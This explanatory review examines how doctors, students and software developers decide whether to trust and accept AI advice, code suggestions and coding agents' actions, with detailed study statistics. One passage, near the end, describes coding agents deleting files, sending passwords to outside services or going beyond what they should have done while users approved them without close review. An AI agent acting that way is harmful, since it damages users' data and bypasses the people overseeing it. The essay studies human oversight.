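Students' average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" barely changed during the project, from 3.08 to 3.15 out of 5, because increases and decreases largely cancelled out. Among students whose trust rose, 57% mentioned correct code, and among those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code. Many in both groups said that a competent programmer was needed to do what Copilot could not. One student had to find the right file without it after it had failed repeatedly.

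This suggests that students responded to what they saw Copilot do. It does not show that they learned how much to rely on it, because Shah and colleagues measured attitudes without comparing them to the correctness of the code each student accepted. A student whose trust rose may have received better suggestions or missed more errors.

People who use LLMs for everyday purposes also vary in how they react to errors. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, which are false statements that an LLM presents as fact. Among those who used LLMs, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% said they trusted LLMs slightly less and 31% much less. Some of this last group probably lost trust during the survey, which showed them an example of a hallucination.

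Unchanged trust can be reasonable if someone already expected errors or mainly uses an LLM to rephrase their own text. But it can also mean they have not noticed any errors. Only 68% of users said they had come across a hallucination, and another 14% were unsure.

About half of the users (51%) said they checked answers selectively, 38% said they always checked and 11% said they never did. Several checked more when a mistake would matter more, which is a good use of limited time. Others checked when an answer seemed strange, which mostly catches the most obvious errors. Ryser and colleagues also found that some people who said they always checked answers accepted summaries without question, so checking was probably less common than reported.

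### How a good record weakens checking

A long run of right answers is evidence that a tool is accurate. A tool that is wrong 3% of the time has only about a 5% chance of giving 100 right answers in a row, so someone who has checked 100 answers and found no errors can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 3% for questions of that kind. Checking the next answer as carefully as the first would be wasteful.

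Suppose a developer's tool is wrong 1% of the time, checking an answer takes five minutes, and an error he misses takes four hours to repair. A check that catches every error saves an average of 0.01 × 240 = 2.4 minutes, less than the five minutes it takes. He sensibly checks only one answer in 20, chosen at random.

Then an update to the tool, or a new kind of task, raises the error rate to 10%. A check is now worth 24 minutes, but he has no way of knowing that until he finds some errors. If he discovers them only through his checks, the average number of answers before he finds the first is

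1 / (0.1 × 0.05) = 200

By then he will have accepted about 19 wrong answers. If he had kept checking every answer, he would have found the first error after about ten. His trust was justified when he formed it, but by acting on it he lost most of the feedback he needed to revise it. The same could happen to a team that reviews a coding agent's pull requests less after each success.

Jones and colleagues found that a confirmed record of right answers made people more willing to accept a false one. They told participants not to consult outside sources, so they could not measure whether people checked less.

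The record may also be worse than it looks, because people who stop checking tend to count an answer as right if nothing goes wrong. The developer at the online shop would do this with his flawed function.

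## How do clinicians respond to right and wrong AI advice?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. Each mammogram came with a suggestion supposedly made by an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

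| Radiologists | Chose the right category when the suggestion was right | Chose the right category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists chose the correct category more than twice as often as the least experienced, but were still wrong more than half the time. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten, a belief that would have given them good reason to follow the AI.

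The mammograms came from real patients, but nobody's care depended on the readings. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the results don't show how many of the 12 they would have misjudged without the suggestions.

### Physicians who could ignore the AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025. They tested whether wrong advice also affects doctors who have learned about its risks and can choose not to look at it. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional resources, or both.

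The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations without errors. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | No errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
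|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include three cases in which the recommendations were correct for both groups. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole gap came from the other three cases, where it would have been about twice as large, or 28 points on the reasoning score. Even then, physicians would have named the correct leading diagnosis in more than half of the cases with errors. Some may have avoided the errors by not consulting ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted it.

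Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors induced automation bias. But their trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much harm the errors did compared with no advice. If physicians would have scored 75% without AI, the correct recommendations raised scores by about ten points and the flawed set lowered them by less than two. If they would have scored 85%, the correct recommendations added nothing and the flawed set lowered scores by almost 12 points. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested a way to reduce the bias.

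### Automation bias or wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that this result resembles the ordinary effect of wrong information. A referral letter with a mistaken diagnosis would probably lower doctors' scores too, and few people would attribute that to a bias towards letters. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on technological suggestions. To show over-reliance, a researcher needs a standard for how much physicians should have relied on a suggestion, such as how they respond to the same suggestion from a colleague, or whether they overlooked evidence against it.

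The objection is fairly strong on the first standard. In the label studies described earlier, doctors accepted advice from an AI and from a human specialist at similar rates. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* also cites research in which physicians were more likely to accept correct diagnostic suggestions than to reject incorrect ones. Qazi and colleagues did not attribute the same errors to a human, so their trial can't show that the source made a difference.

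AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 eye-tracking pilot, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, that offers some evidence on the second standard. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, then again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. On mammograms where the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 39% with the AI and 71% without it. An unmarked image contains no false statement about the patient, so the drop looks more like automation bias than an ordinary mistake caused by wrong information.

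The readers' eyes also rested on these images slightly less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and slightly more briefly (0.54 seconds each time instead of 0.56). This suggests they searched a little less carefully, but the changes seem too small to explain why they missed so many more cancers.

Readers may also have become more reluctant to recall patients in the second round, which would lead them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The results for false alarms are consistent with this explanation. When the AI marked something on a healthy patient's mammogram, readers correctly dismissed it in 39% of cases, compared with 21% when they read alone. The AI reading always came second, so the study can't separate the effect of AI from greater reluctance to recall patients.

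The Qazi trial is therefore good evidence that physicians do worse with wrong recommendations than with right ones, even after a course on LLMs, but weak evidence that they gave the recommendations too much weight because a machine had produced them. More accurate advice would help hospitals either way, but training doctors to be warier of machines would do little good if they would have believed the same error from a colleague.

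### Advice that people trusted less but still accepted

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured trust and behaviour separately. Of the 68 participants in this pilot study, 59 described themselves as registered nurses and nine as physicians. Each assessed 21 fictitious patients. An LLM had written a diagnosis and recommendation for each patient, and 11 of the 21 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether it was right.

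Participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in right ones, but they accepted 374 of the 748 wrong ones (50%). They rejected 112 of the 680 right ones (16%), or 13% excluding the 26 cases in which they ran out of time to answer.

Participants' trust and behaviour agree quite well, although Choudhury and colleagues see a possible gap between them. In their statistical model, average trust in wrong recommendations is around 4, the middle of the scale, so it is not surprising that participants accepted about half of them. The averages can't show whether individual people accepted advice they distrusted.

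Participants could tell right recommendations from wrong ones to a useful extent, accepting 84% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. They made the right choice in 66% of cases, compared with 48% if they had accepted every recommendation and 52% if they had rejected every one. However, the AI in this pilot was unusually inaccurate. If people responded the same way to a tool that was right 90% of the time, they would make the right choice in about 80% of cases, less than the 90% they would get by accepting everything.

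Feedback did not stop participants from accepting wrong advice. After four correct recommendations, 28 of the 68 participants accepted the first wrong one, and every later wrong recommendation was accepted by at least one participant. Trust declined over the session in one series of cases but not in the other. The participants were mostly nurses judging a complete diagnosis that they would not normally make, so many may have had no firm initial judgement to compare with the AI's.

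By contrast, the 223 dermatologists in a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues mostly kept their own answers when they classified skin images with AI advice. They did rely more on right advice than on wrong advice. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Küper and colleagues tested specialists on a task from their own field. Unlike a nurse reading an unfamiliar case, a specialist who already has a diagnosis in mind must change it to follow the AI.

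### Right advice that doctors reject

Keeping one's own answer leads to more mistakes when the AI is usually right. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 doctors who look for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet has changed. The doctors assessed 96 videos of real patients, with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. The right answers were already known from tissue samples, and the assessments had no effect on the patients' treatment.

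Roser and colleagues state that doctors disregarded right advice in 16% of cases. The 16% is a share of all 1,034 decisions in their breakdown, most of which involved no disagreement with the AI. Their counts are also enough to calculate RAIR and RSR.

| | 18 non-experts | 4 experts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR: first wrong, AI right, switched to the right answer | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) | 86 of 240 (36%) |
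| RSR: first right, AI wrong, kept the right answer | 37 of 52 (71%) | 13 of 18 (72%) | 50 of 70 (71%) |

When doctors disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 36% of the time when the AI was right and 29% of the time when they were right themselves, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. The advice raised their accuracy from 69% to 74%, but always following it would have raised it to 85%, the AI's own accuracy.

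The experts started out more accurate than the non-experts (71% compared with 68%), but with AI both groups were right about 74% of the time. The experts had accepted less of the correct advice. There were only four experts, so this could reflect the habits of one or two people.

(The paper's abstract also says that 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect. The 9% is in fact the share of changed decisions in which a doctor dropped a right answer that the AI supported. That happened 11 times, in less than 2% of the cases where both were right at first.)

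Roser and colleagues attribute the doctors' rejection of the AI's advice to algorithm aversion, but doctors who give too much weight to their own first impression would also reject advice, whoever gave it. In interviews, the doctors often could not give a more specific reason for disregarding the AI than that it "did not feel right". They didn't find it hard to use. Non-experts rated its usability at 73.5 out of 100 on average and experts at 85.6, although the experts accepted less of its correct advice.

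The highlighting on the display sometimes stayed in place for more than three seconds and sometimes flickered. It was stable in 82% of the cases where a doctor corrected a mistake, but only 37.5% of the cases where one changed a right answer to a wrong one. Steady highlighting may therefore have been a sign of better advice that could have helped doctors, though the study did not test whether they used it that way.

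Doctors can also fail to benefit from an accurate LLM. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This trial, like the Qazi trial, used written cases. According to Medical Economics, an essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026 argues that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also outperforms the two together. For such tasks, doctors who accept some wrong advice may still be following a sensible policy.

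### Less time to decide

Pathologists often have to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because a genetic test may be unreliable if there are too few. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate this percentage for 20 images. The participants worked alone at first, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half of the images.

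The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one common test requires at least 25% tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI help (7%), participants replaced their own correct answer with the AI's wrong one, and in another 29 they replaced their own wrong answer with the AI's correct one.

The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including many in which the AI was right or the participant had been wrong from the start, so it doesn't follow that participants resisted wrong advice 93% of the time. Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who estimates 27% one week could easily estimate 23% two weeks later, and no participant repeated the task without AI, which would have shown how often that happens.

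Participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 19 times both with and without the time limit. But the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit, compared with 19 without it. They also gave the AI's estimate more weight under the time limit. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without the limit to 0.48 with it, while the weight on their own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

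This greater reliance may have been reasonable. Working alone, participants were off by 13.6 points on average when they had time and 15.3 when they had to hurry. With AI, the average errors were 11.7 and 12.2 points. A time limit can make a person's judgement worse without affecting the AI's, in which case the person should give the AI more weight. But they also have less time to notice when the AI is badly wrong.

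An earlier pathology paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), also suggests that people become less selective when they hurry. Pathologists followed advice more closely when it was near their own estimate, but this tendency weakened under time pressure. At work, pathologists usually hurry because they have many samples to examine, and the study's ten-second countdown may not affect them the same way.

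Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, while those who felt more confident after seeing its advice had relied on it more. The AI's estimate may have reassured them, or they may have followed it more closely because they already felt sure it was right. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Advice that changes a decision without being copied

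Most of these experiments record whether or not a person followed the advice. But Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* that treatment decisions often leave room for something in between. Doctors often treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but too much of either can do harm.

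The researchers first checked their AI against the records of 6,928 patients, whose doctors had not seen its advice while treating them. Overall, the AI's recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the treatments the doctors had given, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases.

They then wrote descriptions of six complex cases from the same database and recruited 228 US critical care physicians. Each physician reviewed four to six cases and chose treatments from 14 to 16 options per case. Five sepsis experts had already rated every option without seeing the AI's advice. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice, and withheld the advice for one case to see what physicians did without it.

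| Advice | Chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose far better treatments than the AI had recommended. They also did reliably better than those who saw options to avoid. However, no kind of advice reliably improved physicians' choices compared with no advice, and the apparent gain from 47.1% to 56.3% could be due to chance.

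Physicians shown a single AI recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when unaided. The increase was about as large for poor advice as for good, which looks like overreliance. But when the advice was poor, physicians also seemed to move towards treatments one step away from it, such as the same amount of fluid with a different plan for vasopressors. They chose such treatments in 38.8% of these decisions, compared with 25.5% when unaided, and these choices were top-rated far more often than choices further from the advice.

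For example, Margaret Kim, one of the six patients, had a kidney infection and very low blood pressure. Physicians who saw a recommendation became 24 percentage points more likely to choose a plan to start a vasopressor only if fluids did not work. The AI could not have recommended this, because its list of treatments contained no conditional plans.

Sivaraman and colleagues think that an unexpected recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient and then adapt the advice. Physicians who saw a single recommendation were more likely to report that the AI had made them second-guess their plan. One wrote that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". This explanation is plausible but tentative, because the researchers decided to analyse the partial changes after collecting the data, and six patients are too few to show how often the best treatment is close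 to a poor recommendation.

RAIR and RSR would miss much of this influence. Suppose a physician first plans to give only fluids, the AI recommends a vasopressor immediately, and she decides to give fluids first and a vasopressor if they fail. If her first plan and the AI's advice are both wrong but her final plan is right, the decision has the pattern 001, which both measures exclude. A record of whether she followed the AI would count the advice as rejected.

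Physicians' opinions of the tool did not reflect the difference either. At the end, they rated its usability on questions adapted from the technology acceptance model, and the ratings did not differ reliably between the three groups. A hospital that chose a display by asking physicians which was easier or more useful might have seen no reason to prefer the single recommendation.

### What expertise protects against

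Experienced doctors are generally better at resisting wrong advice, and the difference can be large. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On scans that the AI had wrongly marked, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

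Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, report what looks like an even greater contrast. They asked 21 clinicians to judge from real, anonymous records whether children might have autism. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, fully trained clinicians were right 66.67% of the time and trainees 0%. But judging from the published percentages, these figures come from only six decisions by trained clinicians and four by trainees. Both groups were highly confident whether the AI was right or wrong.

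The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment still chose the wrong category in most cases where the suggestion was wrong. One likely reason is that expertise helps most when an error conflicts with something the doctor knows or can see. If an AI tool attributed anaemia in a woman of 75 to heavy periods, any family doctor would notice the error. But if a woman of 45 has heavy periods and her anaemia is caused by a bowel tumour, the same suggestion would seem plausible. Heavy periods are a common cause of anaemia, so experience would give the doctor little reason to look for a tumour.

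Experience can also make people reject more advice without making them better at choosing which to reject. The pathologists with more years of practice moved less towards the AI's estimate, which protects their accuracy when the AI is wrong but reduces it when the AI is right. The endoscopy experts seem to have lost accuracy when the AI was right without resisting wrong advice any better than their colleagues.

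The physicians in the Qazi trial had learned how LLMs go wrong, but a doctor can't tell from a general lesson which of six recommendations contains an error. Doctors don't necessarily learn this from practice either. In a study by Vinas and colleagues, doctors still believed in meaningless AI labels after seeing 60 patients' outcomes.

### What trials with real patients add

A study with planted errors measures how doctors respond to wrong advice, but not how often they receive it in practice. The AI in the Nottingham study missed 14 of 40 cancers because the researchers chose the cases that way. Suppose an AI used in ordinary screening misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and its misses make readers 32 percentage points less likely to find those ten. Readers would then miss about three cancers they would otherwise have found. The AI would still do more good than harm if it helped readers find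 at least four more of the other 90.

Trials that assign real patients to care with or without AI can measure the overall result. The largest in Sánchez's review is MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each mammogram in the standard way. AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44%.

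If radiologists had often overlooked cancers because the AI missed them, more cancers should have been found between screenings. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That difference could be due to chance, and the data do not rule out an increase of up to 18% with AI, but a large increase is unlikely. The trial did not record how often radiologists accepted wrong advice. Some may have done so, but any resulting losses were evidently smaller than the gains from using AI.

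Colonoscopy trials have had similar results. In one with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without. Regular use may also weaken the skill doctors need to recognise wrong advice. In another study, doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became part of their routine. That study compared two periods without random assignment, so another change between them may have caused the drop.

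Comparable evidence is harder to find for LLMs. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised studies have used written cases or structured tasks. A simulated consultation is more realistic because the doctor has to gather information while the AI makes suggestions, though no patient is at risk.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial with real patients. The researchers checked whether doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. A computer program could not reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not, and the diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ clearly either. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt the LLM's content directly.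 It is reasonable evidence against widespread copying, but these comparisons could miss a doctor occasionally accepting a wrong diagnosis, since that would hardly change the overall pattern. Copying would also be hard to detect if the chatbot mostly wrote what doctors would have concluded anyway.

### The risk of being sued

Unlike doctors in experiments, doctors in practice can be sued for a wrong answer, and they may worry about how a court would view a decision to overrule an AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, describes research in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues presented mock jurors with invented malpractice cases. In each case, a radiologist had missed something on a scan. One patient suffered permanent brain damage from a bleed, and the other died of lung cancer.

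Jurors sided with the patient more often when an AI had flagged the problem the radiologist missed than when the AI had also found nothing wrong. When the AI had flagged it, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Fewer jurors did so when they also learned the AI's error rate.

An AI's warning can be a good reason to look at a scan again, but the risk of losing a lawsuit gives doctors a reason to accept the warning that is unrelated to the evidence about the patient. For example, a radiologist who is almost certain that a spot marked by the AI is harmless may still order another scan, because overruling the AI would look bad in court if she turned out to be wrong. An unnecessary scan costs money and worries the patient, but is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. Bernstein warns that this could encourage more "defensive medicine".

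Fear of lawsuits pushes doctors to follow the AI mainly when it raises an alarm. A radiologist who orders a scan after the AI found nothing has little to fear from a jury. This fear may therefore lead doctors to accept more false alarms without making them more likely to accept a false all-clear.

The research measured jurors' decisions, so it doesn't show how often doctors accept advice for this reason. The jurors knew that the patient had come to harm and that the AI had been right. They didn't see the other scans on which the same AI might have raised a false alarm, which may be why learning its error rate made some of them more lenient.

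In November 2026, the AMA called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Bernstein and colleagues found that double-checking AI results could lower doctors' risk of losing a lawsuit. Double-checking could also help doctors find the AI's mistakes, if they have the time.

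## How do software developers decide which AI code to accept?

Developers can often test AI advice as soon as they receive it, which doctors can rarely do, but developers also have to make many more decisions about it. A code editor shows a suggested line or block in grey as the developer types, and the developer accepts it with a single keystroke. A coding agent may pause for permission before it runs a command or opens a file. When the agent has finished, someone reviews its work as a pull request and approves it or requests changes.

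| Decision | What the developer sees | What the developer can check | What acceptance fails to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a suggestion | A few grey lines at the cursor | Whether the lines fit the surrounding code and, once accepted, whether they run | Whether the developer kept the lines or ever tested them |
| Approving an agent's action | A command or a request for access | Whether the action belongs to the task and what it could damage | What the command did to files and data |
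| Approving a pull request | The changed lines, a description and test results | Whether the change does what the description promises | How closely the reviewer read it, and how the code behaves in untested cases |

### Suggestions in the editor

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,329 interactions between developers and an AI coding tool at a large technology company. The logs covered six months of work by 113 developers on 12 projects. The study looked for features that differed clearly between accepted and rejected suggestions.

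Most of the features linked to acceptance described the developer or the project. Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted a larger share of suggestions in the previous week, if they saw suggestions less often, or if acceptance had already been high in their project. The length of the suggestion and its similarity to the code above it made no clear difference.

Jiang and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict, before each suggestion appeared, whether the developer would accept it. The network used 12 inputs, none of which described the suggestion. It was right 92.2% of the time on a set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions.

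Developers may still be judging what each suggestion contains. If the tool is good at one team's work and poor at another's, past acceptance will predict future acceptance even if everyone reads carefully. Developers also accepted more suggestions in older versions of the editor. The company says this is because its model had learned from older code and became less useful as software libraries changed. If that is right, developers were responding to quality. But the logs don't record whether any suggestion was correct, so they can't show whether the developers who accepted most were careless or got better suggestions.

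### Why acceptance rate is a poor measure of quality

Two developers who each accept 30 of 100 suggestions have the same acceptance rate, even if one accepts only correct suggestions and 12 of the other's 30 are wrong.

Developers also reject code for reasons unrelated to correctness. In Jiang and colleagues' study at one company, some developers rejected suggestions that arrived too slowly or interrupted them too often. A developer who already knows what to type may ignore a correct suggestion because reading it would take longer than finishing the line.

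Programmers may later change or delete AI code they have accepted. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports what 55 programming students did with single-line suggestions during a class exercise. The average student saw about 73 suggestions.

| What the student did | Average number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it and left it unchanged | 18.4 | 25% |
| Accepted it, then edited it at once | 17.7 | 24% |
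| Accepted it, then deleted it at once | 0.6 | 1% |
| Ignored it | 36.3 | 50% |

The acceptance rate was therefore either 25% or 50%, depending on whether it includes suggestions that students changed or deleted straight away.

The researchers also planted some wrong suggestions, such as subtracting one from a counter when the program needed to add one. Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key accepted more of the planted errors (correlation 0.73). Much of this correlation follows automatically, since anyone who accepts every suggestion also accepts every error. But accepting planted errors was only weakly correlated with how many tests the student's finished program passed (−0.17). Some students may have fixed the errors later, and many had trouble with the exercise for other reasons.

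A better measure is how much AI code remains in the final program. *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025) followed people using an Amazon coding assistant and found that 39% of the assistant's lines remained unedited at the end of the first task, 58% at the end of the second and 66% at the end of the third. The researchers suggest that participants grew more confident in the tool, though the later tasks may also have suited it better. Under either explanation, the remaining lines could still be wrong, like the flawed function that the developer at the online shop would have kept in full.

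### Reading, running and testing

For *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), Latif, Raihan and colleagues asked 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers, how they check AI code. A quarter said they read every line thoroughly before running it. Another 44.8% said they read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% said they skimmed it or ran it immediately.

Developers most often checked AI code by running it and looking at the output (73.3%) or by working through the logic in their heads (66.4%). Only 26.7% used unit tests, which are small automated tests of one part of a program, and 20.7% had a colleague review the code.

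All but one respondent had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully said this happened less often (a correlation of −0.53). They were also less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (−0.68).

These figures are self-reports from a single survey, so they can't show that careful reading prevents bugs. As Latif and colleagues point out, conscientious people may do many things differently. People who think of themselves as careful may also remember fewer of their mistakes. But people who skim may never discover the bugs they accepted, which would make the real association stronger than the reported one.

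The share of people who read every line stayed between 10% and 13% among those with up to seven years of programming experience, then rose to about half among the 41 people with eight years or more.

Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build a small application with their own AI tools. One accepted code he doubted because he had already paid for the AI to write it, and planned to fix any bugs later. Partway through, the researchers asked each developer to explain or change part of the application. Those who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file, but three others could not find it. Two who had written almost none of the code were just as quick, because their teams' instructions had made the AI follow a structure they already knew.

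Participants and survey respondents described bugs in code that had worked when demonstrated. In one case, an AI's fix had disabled the program's checks on user input without any warning. A developer who ran that program only with ordinary input would have seen nothing wrong, as happened at the online shop.

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, collected 527 accounts from researchers who write code for their own work. Each researcher described one recent task and how they had judged the AI's output. About 53% mentioned running the code, 3% automated tests and 2% review by another person. These shares are lower than in Latif and colleagues' survey partly because the researchers wrote freely about one occasion, while Latif's respondents ticked every method they used. Scientists also tend to test their code less formally than software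 engineers do.

The respondents' confidence in their own evaluation was more closely related to their confidence in the AI and in their ability to do the task alone than to the checks they described, to which it was not reliably related. A colleague who hears "I'm sure this works" may therefore want to ask how the person checked.

Some people check one AI's answer with another. Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, studied 43 software students who used AI throughout a team project. In a group discussion, one student who had been stuck recalled trying a different model to save time, but it "kept giving similar answers". Another knew that a database request kept failing because a time was in the wrong format, but could not work out why the format was wrong. The first model kept suggesting wrong fixes, but a second immediately found the cause.

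Although the models disagreed, the second student had better evidence than the first, who had matching answers, because two models can share a mistake and the second student could see whether the request succeeded. These two recollections don't show how often a second model helps. Cassee and colleagues add that switching models fixed the bug but didn't improve the second student's understanding, which may leave the student just as dependent on AI for the next bug.

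### Approving what an agent does

An agent can write correct code and still do harm along the way, for example by deleting a folder or sending a password to an outside service. The finished code may not show that this happened. Developers can block such an action if the agent has to request permission first, but the request often gives them too little information to tell whether the action is harmful.

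*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. A developer has to read the script to know what it does, and the request may be one of hundreds.

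Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, tested whether people who review code carefully also review coding agents' actions carefully. They surveyed 203 developers who use these agents, 202 of whom described how they review code. The survey also asked how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review, including running destructive commands, reading secret files and accessing the internet.

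| | Often approved at least one type without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all AI code | 64 of 105 (61%) |
| Other developers | 65 of 97 (67%) |

The difference could easily be due to chance. The survey is too small to rule out a moderate benefit of careful habits, but it gives no sign of a large one.

This measure also makes no distinction between developers who approve internet searches without close review and those who do the same for commands that delete data, although the former may be making sensible use of limited time. Respondents did distinguish between risks to some extent, as 36% often approved access to the internet or other connected services without close review, compared with 21% for secret files.

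Some specific habits predicted developers' approvals better than general carefulness did. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve four of the seven types, including destructive commands, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear about and how many requests they approve. Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to examine requests less closely.

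Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners' decisions about an agent's actions depended on what the action could damage, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. Salerno and colleagues warn that someone who repeatedly approves the same request may be tired of being asked, so a tool should not treat those approvals as a lasting preference. They also cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

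### Four hundred reviewers

When an agent submits its work as a pull request, the reviewer can read all the changed code and take as long as necessary. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked whether reviewers become less careful as they see more of this work. They used about seven months of 2025 records from public projects on GitHub, a website where developers store and review code. From these they selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents, and analysed their 11,429 reviews.

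A reviewer on GitHub can approve a pull request, request changes or only comment. Yu and colleagues divided the reviews into deciles by how much experience the reviewer had with agents' pull requests at the time.

| | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
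| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

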